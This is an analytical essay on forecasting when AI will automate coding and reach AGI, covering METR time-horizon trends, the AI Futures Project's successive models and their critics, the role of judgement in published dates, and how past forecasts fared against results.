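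The measurements have not settled whether time horizons are growing exponentially or faster. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling time falls from 196 days to 89 as the starting year moves later, which could reflect continuing acceleration or a single change of pace. AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and this could have shifted the trend to a steeper exponential.

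### When a model can do nearly all the tasks

METR needs tasks that the best models fail, because the task length at which success falls to 50% must lie within the range the suite covers. By early 2026 few such tasks remained. METR (2026) reported in February that most tasks in the original suite took its human contractors eight hours or less. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

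The uncertainty grew accordingly. On the suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the successor model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each one. When a model fails only a few long tasks, a sample that omits several of them puts the 50% point far beyond the longest task METR tested.

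At four months per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than 14 months of progress. The measurement is consistent with the model being anywhere from five months behind the trend to ten months ahead of it. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours from this suite are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, but relied partly on additional evidence from Anthropic.

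The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer tasks makes the trend measurable again, but it remains unclear how much of an engineer's or researcher's job resembles these tasks.

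Forecasters can get around the shortage of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them into a single scale of model capability, so harder benchmarks still separate models that have mastered easier ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. In its model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Epoch AI's figures suggest that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, in which case each tenfold increase adds roughly 15 points.

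But a score of 161 has no everyday meaning, and nobody can say directly which score an Automated Coder (AC) would have. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Converting scores into time horizons adds further uncertainty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons inferred this way are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show.

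### The models of April and December 2025

The AI Futures Project has used these trends in three successive models. Its April 2025 model, published with *AI 2027*, estimated in two ways when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than an AC. The "time horizon extension" variant extended METR's trend to the horizon such a coder would need. The "benchmarks and gaps" variant forecast when AI would reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems, and added time to close the gaps between that benchmark and real engineering, where AI must, for example, handle large codebases with little feedback. According to the AI Futures Project, the two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes and missing factors in both.

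Extending a trend into the future by date assumes that whatever drives it will continue at the same pace. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead ties ability to effective compute. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year, so that each tenfold increase brings three doublings. If a shortage of chips or power later slows growth so that a tenfold increase takes two years, the horizon will double every eight months.

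The model simulates, step by step, how companies add computing power and researchers, AI takes over a growing share of the coding, and faster coding leads to better algorithms, which raise effective compute further. METR's trend determines how much effective compute an AC requires. Once an AC exists, the model also simulates the automation of research taste, on the way to a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI.

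Forecasters enter a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, and the model runs many simulations with values drawn from those distributions. The median date across the simulations can differ considerably from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The website displayed the date based on median inputs, which later contributed to confusion in the press.

The new model gave later dates mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before coding is fully automated. In the April model, that early speedup had made the predicted date for the superhuman coder earlier.

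### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wanted an alternative to time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an AC needs and people disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC requires, coding uplift and company revenue, and they give uplift the most weight.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a worker. A value of 1 means no speed-up, so the gain from AI is uplift minus 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this gain grows exponentially:

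months to AC = D × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the milestone in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. The table shows how the forecast date changes with the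 uplift value.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | March 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The method's main advantage over time horizons is that the date depends less on the choice of target. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months, whereas possible time-horizon targets range from a year of work to infinity. The method's weakness is that estimates of the present uplift vary widely. Even with a fixed doubling time of 5 months, Anthropic's survey and the low end of METR's study lead to dates about two and a half years apart, because the gains they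 imply, 3 and 0.04, differ by about six doublings.

The 3.5-month doubling time in the first row also involves a correction. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Extending that rate from an uplift of 4 would bring an AC in January 2027. But the later survey reflected Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the long-run trend of Anthropic's ECI scores. Lifland and colleagues recalculated the rate as if the model had come out when the trend implied. This spread the twelvefold rise over about a year, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's impression that growth was slower.

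Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, so experiments would be better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had made someone 1.5 times as fast as without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. Their gain from AI would have more than tripled, from 50% to 170%, between models released about four months apart, which would be very rapid growth. But the pilot covered a single task, chosen partly because its result is easy to measure, and did not test anyone without AI.

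The full model uses today's uplift and its doubling time to determine how coding tasks vary in difficulty for AI, then calculates when AI could do all of them. In this model, uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as an AC approaches.

For revenue, the group fits an exponential curve linking the ECI to the leading AI developer's annualized revenue (its latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters then guess what a company's annualized revenue would be when it first had an AC. They expect revenue growth to slow from its recent tenfold a year and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue moves the forecast date by about 15 months. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and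 how much computing power a company devotes to customers rather than research.

All three methods gave similar AC dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would produce. The agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and each method relies on the same projections of effective compute.

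### The team's dates from 2021 to August 2026

The table gives each forecaster's all-things-considered medians. In these forecasts, "AGI" means TED-AI, and "coding" means an AC except in April 2025, when it means a superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, AGI | Lifland, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | | | 2050 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | | | |
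| January 2024 | 2027 | | 2038 | |
| Mid-2024 | | | 2035 | |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | | 2032 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | | 2031 | 2030 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | | 2033 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | January 2035 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | November 2027 | | January 2030 |

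The AGI dates for April 2026 are based on the group's statement that these medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, published his first dates in August 2026, with an AC median of January 2029.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026. Nearly all of the convergence came from Lifland. He had previously allowed for the possibility that people drawn to AI safety tend to favour early dates, then moved his forecast earlier as AI exceeded his expectations. He also recalls spending a lot of time in 2024 around people with shorter timelines, so some of the change may not reflect evidence about AI.

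Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025, even though time horizons were growing faster than before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024. But he had seen reasonable arguments for a much larger jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August, as companies expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and at the 2025 rate it would take about eight more months for horizons to reach eight hours. Kokotajlo gave his end-of-2029 median the day after discussing timelines with Greenblatt. Lifland's dates moved later after corrections to the April model, evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and early results from the December model.

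In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's new suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

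A simple exponential gives a rough estimate of how much each change matters. Starting from a 3-hour horizon, reaching three working years takes 60 months if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months and 44 months if it doubles every 4. Also lowering the target to one working year reduces this to 38 months. The faster trend therefore accounts for about 16 months of the roughly 23-month reduction, and the lower target accounts for the rest. Kokotajlo's actual AC median moved about 18 months.

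By August the three forecasters still agreed much more about early dates than late ones.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 10% dates fall within five months of each other, while their 90% dates span forty years. They use the same model, so these differences come from the inputs they chose and the adjustments they made to its results.

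### How newspapers overstated the shift of 2025

When the December 2025 model came out, newspapers correctly reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed back their date. But the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode of 2027 with the new model's output at median inputs. That comparison would have shown a delay even if the forecasters had not changed their views.

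Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Measuring from the old mode of 2027 instead overstates the change by a year. Those four newspapers also treated the website's default display, which used Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view. Someone who made both mistakes with the AGI dates would compare 2027 with Lifland's January 2035 and find a delay of seven and a half years, three times the actual change in Kokotajlo's median.

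The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* also implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The group had stressed its uncertainty when it published the scenario, but it accepts that comparing the dates was an easy mistake, because it had given little prominence to its old medians or its new mode. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. By April 2026 he had moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier, reversing part of his previous two-and-a-half-year delay.

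## How much of a published date is judgement

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland use the same model and follow the same news, yet in August 2026 their median dates for an Automated Coder (AC) ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. A sceptic could argue from this that the model has little influence on the dates, and that the same is true across the field. Surveys, panels and forecasting sites publish people's judgements directly. Modellers use judgement to set the few unmeasured inputs that decide the date, then adjust the result by hand. Anyone comparing several models must also judge how far to trust each one. On this view, the equations mostly turn one set of opinions into another and make the result look more scientific.

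The history of *AI 2027* partly supports the sceptic. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024. That estimate came from an intuition that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those. The timelines model came later, so it did not produce the date, and Lifland calls it mainly an explanation of the group's reasoning. Moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, but Kokotajlo has said that the group would have done it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

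### Inputs nobody has measured

Even a calculation with few inputs needs some judgement. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecaster still has to guess how long the growth will last and how much revenue would indicate AGI. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward to spring 2030, while if revenue only doubled each year, it would not reach $100 trillion until 2038.

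The April 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027* had many more inputs. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), published that June by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, examined its code. The simpler version of the model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The model assigned a 45% probability to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

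titotal objected most to that curve. The authors had given no equation for it, no uncertainty around the 10% and few reasons to prefer it to other steepening curves. One of their reasons even pointed the other way. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this makes progress look faster than it really is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The curve also made the starting point almost irrelevant. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. A simplified calculation shows why, using Lifland's ten-year target, 2,000 hours to a working year and no speed-up of research by AI.

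| Each doubling is shorter by | Months from 15 minutes | Months from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 | 234 |
| 5% | 51 | 84 |
| 10% (the authors' value) | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the exponential forecast by more than 13 years and the authors' superexponential forecast by eight months.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because in its theory doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, whatever the date. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't resolve the differences between the rows. From the real starting point, going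 from 0% to 15% moves the date by almost four years, and there is hardly any evidence about which value is right.

Lifland did look for some. He estimated from his own coding experience how much harder each doubling would be, without checking what his answers implied for the date. His answers suggested that the curve was too steep for short tasks compared with long ones, but he found no better curve that was equally simple. He kept it for the next model, with each doubling 8% shorter. He did not consider his intuitions strong evidence, but he thought they were substantial compared with what else was available. In the December 2025 model, replacing the curve with a pure exponential and leaving the other inputs unchanged moved Kokotajlo's date for an AC five years later, to 2034. Assuming the faster doublings of recent years brought the exponential's date back to 2030.

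### What past data could settle

METR had published only 11 data points, too few to decide between the curves. titotal fitted two steepening curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and saw almost no difference in how well they fitted. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit the data, given plausible excuses for ignoring some points, but endorsed none of them. The table shows when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

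| Curve | Six weeks of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slowly steepening curve fitted to all the points | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

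The June 2025 data could not rule out the first two curves, but another year of measurements has. Six weeks of work is about 250 hours, and the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May 2026 was just over three hours.

titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI at all, which makes no sense. The cause turned out to be a bug. The authors expected AI to speed up research 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder existed, and the code had to fill in the values between. It took the geometric mean of the two, which gave a speed-up of 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean to the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Correcting this mistake alone moved the median for a superhuman coder nine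 months later. It also made the superexponential curve match past time horizons quite well, but the authors admit that this was luck, since they had not checked the match before publishing.

Another part of the model appeared to rest on data but was mostly opinion. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the "benchmarks and gaps" version, which started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench. The authors guessed where scores would level off, fitted an S-curve to past scores, and got an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation used ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic entered instead. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The authors replied that they had adjusted the fitted dates on purpose and had listed their own dates in the write-up. They agreed that the write-up was unclear, and dropped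 RE-Bench from their next model.

The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The two suggested corrections and improvements, and the group made a few small ones of its own. With Lifland's inputs, these changes moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group also added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

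In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz traces much of the remaining dispute to how closely a model has to match past data, and thinks titotal demands too close a match in places. He seems right about the oldest data points, since nobody is sure what a two-second time horizon for GPT-3 means. His argument is weaker as a defence of the bug, which running the model backwards once would have revealed.

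### A requirement cut from three years to one

A forecaster can also change an input because of a personal impression. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon an AC needs from three years to one. The AI Futures Project cites only the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as the reason, and no measurement connects that model's performance to either figure.

The change could still be reasonable. If a model with a horizon of some hours turns out to be more useful to programmers than expected, a shorter horizon may be enough to replace them. But Opus 4.6 also influenced the forecast through its measured horizon, which was one of the results that led Kokotajlo to assume faster doublings. He was not necessarily counting the same evidence twice, since the length of task a model can finish and its usefulness are different observations, but an outsider can't check whether he kept them separate.

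This change had a fairly small effect, though. It moved the date by about six months if growth is exponential, and by only about two if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The faster trend, which METR had measured, moved the date more than this change, which was the one most obviously based on a personal impression.

### Adjustments after the calculation

Forecasters also change what comes out of the model. The table compares the output for coding milestones with what each person published.

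| Forecaster | When | Model's output | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | Median of December 2028 | Median of 2030 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Median of late 2030 | Median of mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Median of about 2029 | Same median, wider range |
| Halstead | August 2026 | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Median of about December 2027 | Median one month earlier |

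Lifland's first adjustment has held up well. He had allowed for unknown problems, and several turned up in the model itself. After the corrections, the simpler version's median was only a few months from his date of 2030. No superhuman coder exists yet, so 2030 could still be wrong, but his judgement was a better guide than the uncorrected model. In December 2025 he allowed less for unknown mistakes because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly, but his total adjustment stayed about as large, partly because of data shortages.

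Kokotajlo's choice in December 2025 counts against the sceptic's view that models only restate their makers' opinions. When the model gave a later date than his intuition did, he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He did widen the range, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

Halstead made some of his August 2026 adjustments by feel. He thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which almost doubled the chance of a later arrival. But he wrote down a rule for the step from an AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, so he gave each simulation an upper limit on how long the step could take, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. With 25%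 probability, he also imposed a minimum of six months to allow for delays that the equations might omit. These numbers are also guesses, but readers can see and replace them.

The adjustments to the medians are all around two years or less, while Kokotajlo's choice between an exponential and a superexponential curve made a difference of five years. Judgement therefore affects the date mostly through choices made before the calculation, which readers are less likely to notice.

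### Weighing one model against another

A reader who distrusts any single model can combine several, but the result then depends on how much weight each one gets. In Epoch AI's January 2023 review, eight staff members divided their trust among five models.

| Model | Chance of arrival by 2050 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | 47% | 2052 | 50% | 14–83% |
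| Semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 28% | 8–50% |
| Phase transitions in the economy | 8% | After 2100 | 16% | 4–29% |
| Count of insights still needed | 8% | After 3000 | 3% | 0–15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 3% | 0–7% |

Two colleagues judging the same five models gave Biological Anchors weights of 83% and 14%. By a rough calculation from the review's figures, the first colleague's weights give about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and nearly 70% by 2100, with a median before 2070. The second colleague's weights give 16% and about 33%, with a median after 2100.

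The models with the latest dates use the fewest facts about AI. One of them, Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, still depends on judgement as much as any model with an early date. It treats the history of AI as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next one is to succeed. The textbook formula for this, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt, then in 2020 the chance of success by 2050 was 30/95, or 32%. Davidson rejected the plain rule because it implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He replaced that figure with a much lower one and got 11% for 2050. A forecaster must also judge whether an attempt is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work.

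Weights matter much less for the judgement-based forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed. These ranged from 40% to 63% for arrival by 2050, so any weighted average falls within that range. This agreement doesn't necessarily make them more reliable than the models, because the forecasters had read some of the same models and one another's forecasts. Cotra, for example, made her personal forecast by adjusting the one in Biological Anchors.

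The AI Futures Project's comparison of forecasting methods, from December 2025, is more recent but gives no numerical weights. By then, models were giving much earlier dates. Davidson's other model, the extension of Biological Anchors, gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once updated with recent growth rates, and Epoch AI's own model, GATE, gave 2034. In Epoch AI's review, the combined models had given a later date than the combined judgements, but now these models give earlier dates than the survey of researchers or the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The change is partly due to better data and partly due to selection, since the comparison leaves out semi-informative priors and the count of insights, in effect giving them a weight of zero.

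### What a critic can do with a model

A model can contain a lot of judgement, as the sceptic's argument shows, and still be better than judgement alone, because other people can find its mistakes. titotal could run the code backwards only because the authors had published it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, mentions a simpler test. Its author doubted the superexponential curve and set the curve's probability to about zero. Readers can't change an assumption in this way when a panellist gives only an answer of 2050.

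Kokotajlo disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Looking into the details, he found that Sanders expected transformative AI to need 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation to run than GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too much, and the two could then argue about that number.

Writing a model down can also reveal an assumption its builders did not know they had made. The December 2025 model put a superhuman coder about five years later than the April one, comparing the versions with superexponential growth and Lifland's median inputs. The group attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI research tools. One reason is that the old equations assumed better algorithms never get harder to find, which nobody in the group had noticed. Another year came from adding the computation that experiments need, and another from slower projected growth in computing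 power and staff. About one year came from changes to other inputs, mostly those for the time horizon trend. A purely intuitive forecast may contain the same oversight, but it would be much harder to find without equations to check.

titotal's answer is that a complicated model can be worse than a simple one. With enough adjustable inputs it can fit almost any past, and its graphs lead readers to trust it too much. titotal offers no alternative date and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agrees with the advice but thinks it leaves the question open, because people act on some date whether they state it or not. Someone who starts law school and ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away. He is right that nobody can avoid a forecast altogether, although this justifies using a flawed model only if it improves on the forecaster's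 intuition.

### Three methods and one forecaster

Agreement between different methods would be good evidence that a model improves on intuition. Kokotajlo treated the close match between his August 2026 dates from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue as such evidence. Those dates also fitted a comparison with *AI 2027*, which puts the arrival of an AC in mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. He became somewhat more confident as a result.

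But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, four months after publishing a median of mid-2028. The group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling his uplift inputs. The comparison with *AI 2027* also depends partly on the group's own estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

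Such close agreement is a reason for suspicion. If three methods had independent errors of about two years each, their dates would fall within six months of one another only about one time in sixty. Either the methods are much more accurate than that, they share their errors, or the forecaster was lucky. Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift is probably not accurate enough for the first explanation, since replacing his value of 2 with 1.2 delays the date by a year. Shared errors are more likely. Lifland also used all three methods, and his published median was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, so the date seems to depend more on the forecaster than on the method. A better test would have a different person apply each method and choose its inputs without knowing the others' results.

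### Where the argument holds

The sceptic is entirely right about surveys, panels and Metaculus, whether the dates they give are early or late. A respondent may have consulted a model, but readers see only the answer. Changing only the wording of a question moved the researchers' date by 17 years. Such forecasts may still be accurate, but nobody can trace an error to its source.

In Biological Anchors, the argument holds for the amount of computation AGI requires and for the weights on the anchors. It is weaker for the growth rates, which later measurements corrected.

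In trend models, judgement matters more the further ahead the date is. Suppose the time horizon doubles in four months and forecasters disagree about whether each later doubling will be 10% shorter. Two doublings take 8 months if the doubling time stays constant and 7.6 if it shrinks, a difference of less than two weeks. Ten doublings take 40 months or 26. Next year's time horizon can therefore be forecast mostly from measurements, but a date for AGI in the 2030s depends mostly on judgement. Turning even next year's forecast into a date for an AC requires a judgement about how long a time horizon an AC needs.

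## Past forecasts scored against results

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so the judgement behind AGI dates can be checked against a long record. Every predicted date that has passed was too early. Since 2022, it has also become possible to check many forecasts of smaller, nearer developments, such as the next year's benchmark scores. Most of the errors in these forecasts underestimated progress.

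### Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. People with relevant expertise made 62 of the 95 predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

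Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, says people expect AI near the end of their own lives, but soon enough to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second theory says people always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is close enough to make the work matter but far enough away that a failed prediction won't embarrass them during their career. This theory fit the predictions better. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%).

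Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence, since two thirds of the experts gave some other time until AI. They are more troubled that experts, amateurs and the people behind 15 predictions that had already failed all gave much the same range of years until AI. Most of the failed predictions dated from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field collapsed. The experts also often disagreed with one another by fifty years.

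One weakness of the data is that Armstrong coded the dates by himself. He also used a date unchanged when someone predicted only a partial AI, or only a superintelligent one, so the 95 dates do not refer to a single milestone. A survey counted as one prediction however many people answered it. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s seems to have been counted this way, although most of his respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014 and were right. People who publish a date may well expect AI sooner than their colleagues who don't.

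The study also compares how far ahead people predicted, not how accurate they were. By 2012, only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed. If AGI arrives in 2030, someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right, even if they chose that number out of the same habit as someone who said it in 1960. Past failures are a good reason to put a wide range around any AGI date, but they do little to help us choose between 2030 and 2050.

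Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly at predicting AGI dates because they get no feedback. Research on expertise finds that judgement works best where people quickly learn whether they were right. Questions that resolve within a few years at least make such feedback possible.

### The tournament of 2022

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for advanced AI, also included many short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four results in AI.

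| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because a language model that improves at one of these tests usually improves at the others. Both groups therefore missed something closer to one large surprise than four. Multiplying their probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which overstates how unlikely each group thought the results were. On average, the experts gave the results about two and a half times as much probability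 as the superforecasters did.

The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A habit of expecting little change can't explain why they underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in these technologies, so something about AI in particular misled them.

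Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. As individuals, they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This gives some support to trend models over short periods, though a rule that did well on questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons may not do well on AI.

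### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict that year's AI progress. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI described them as fairly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were not generally too high, although such a group might be expected to overestimate progress.

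| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
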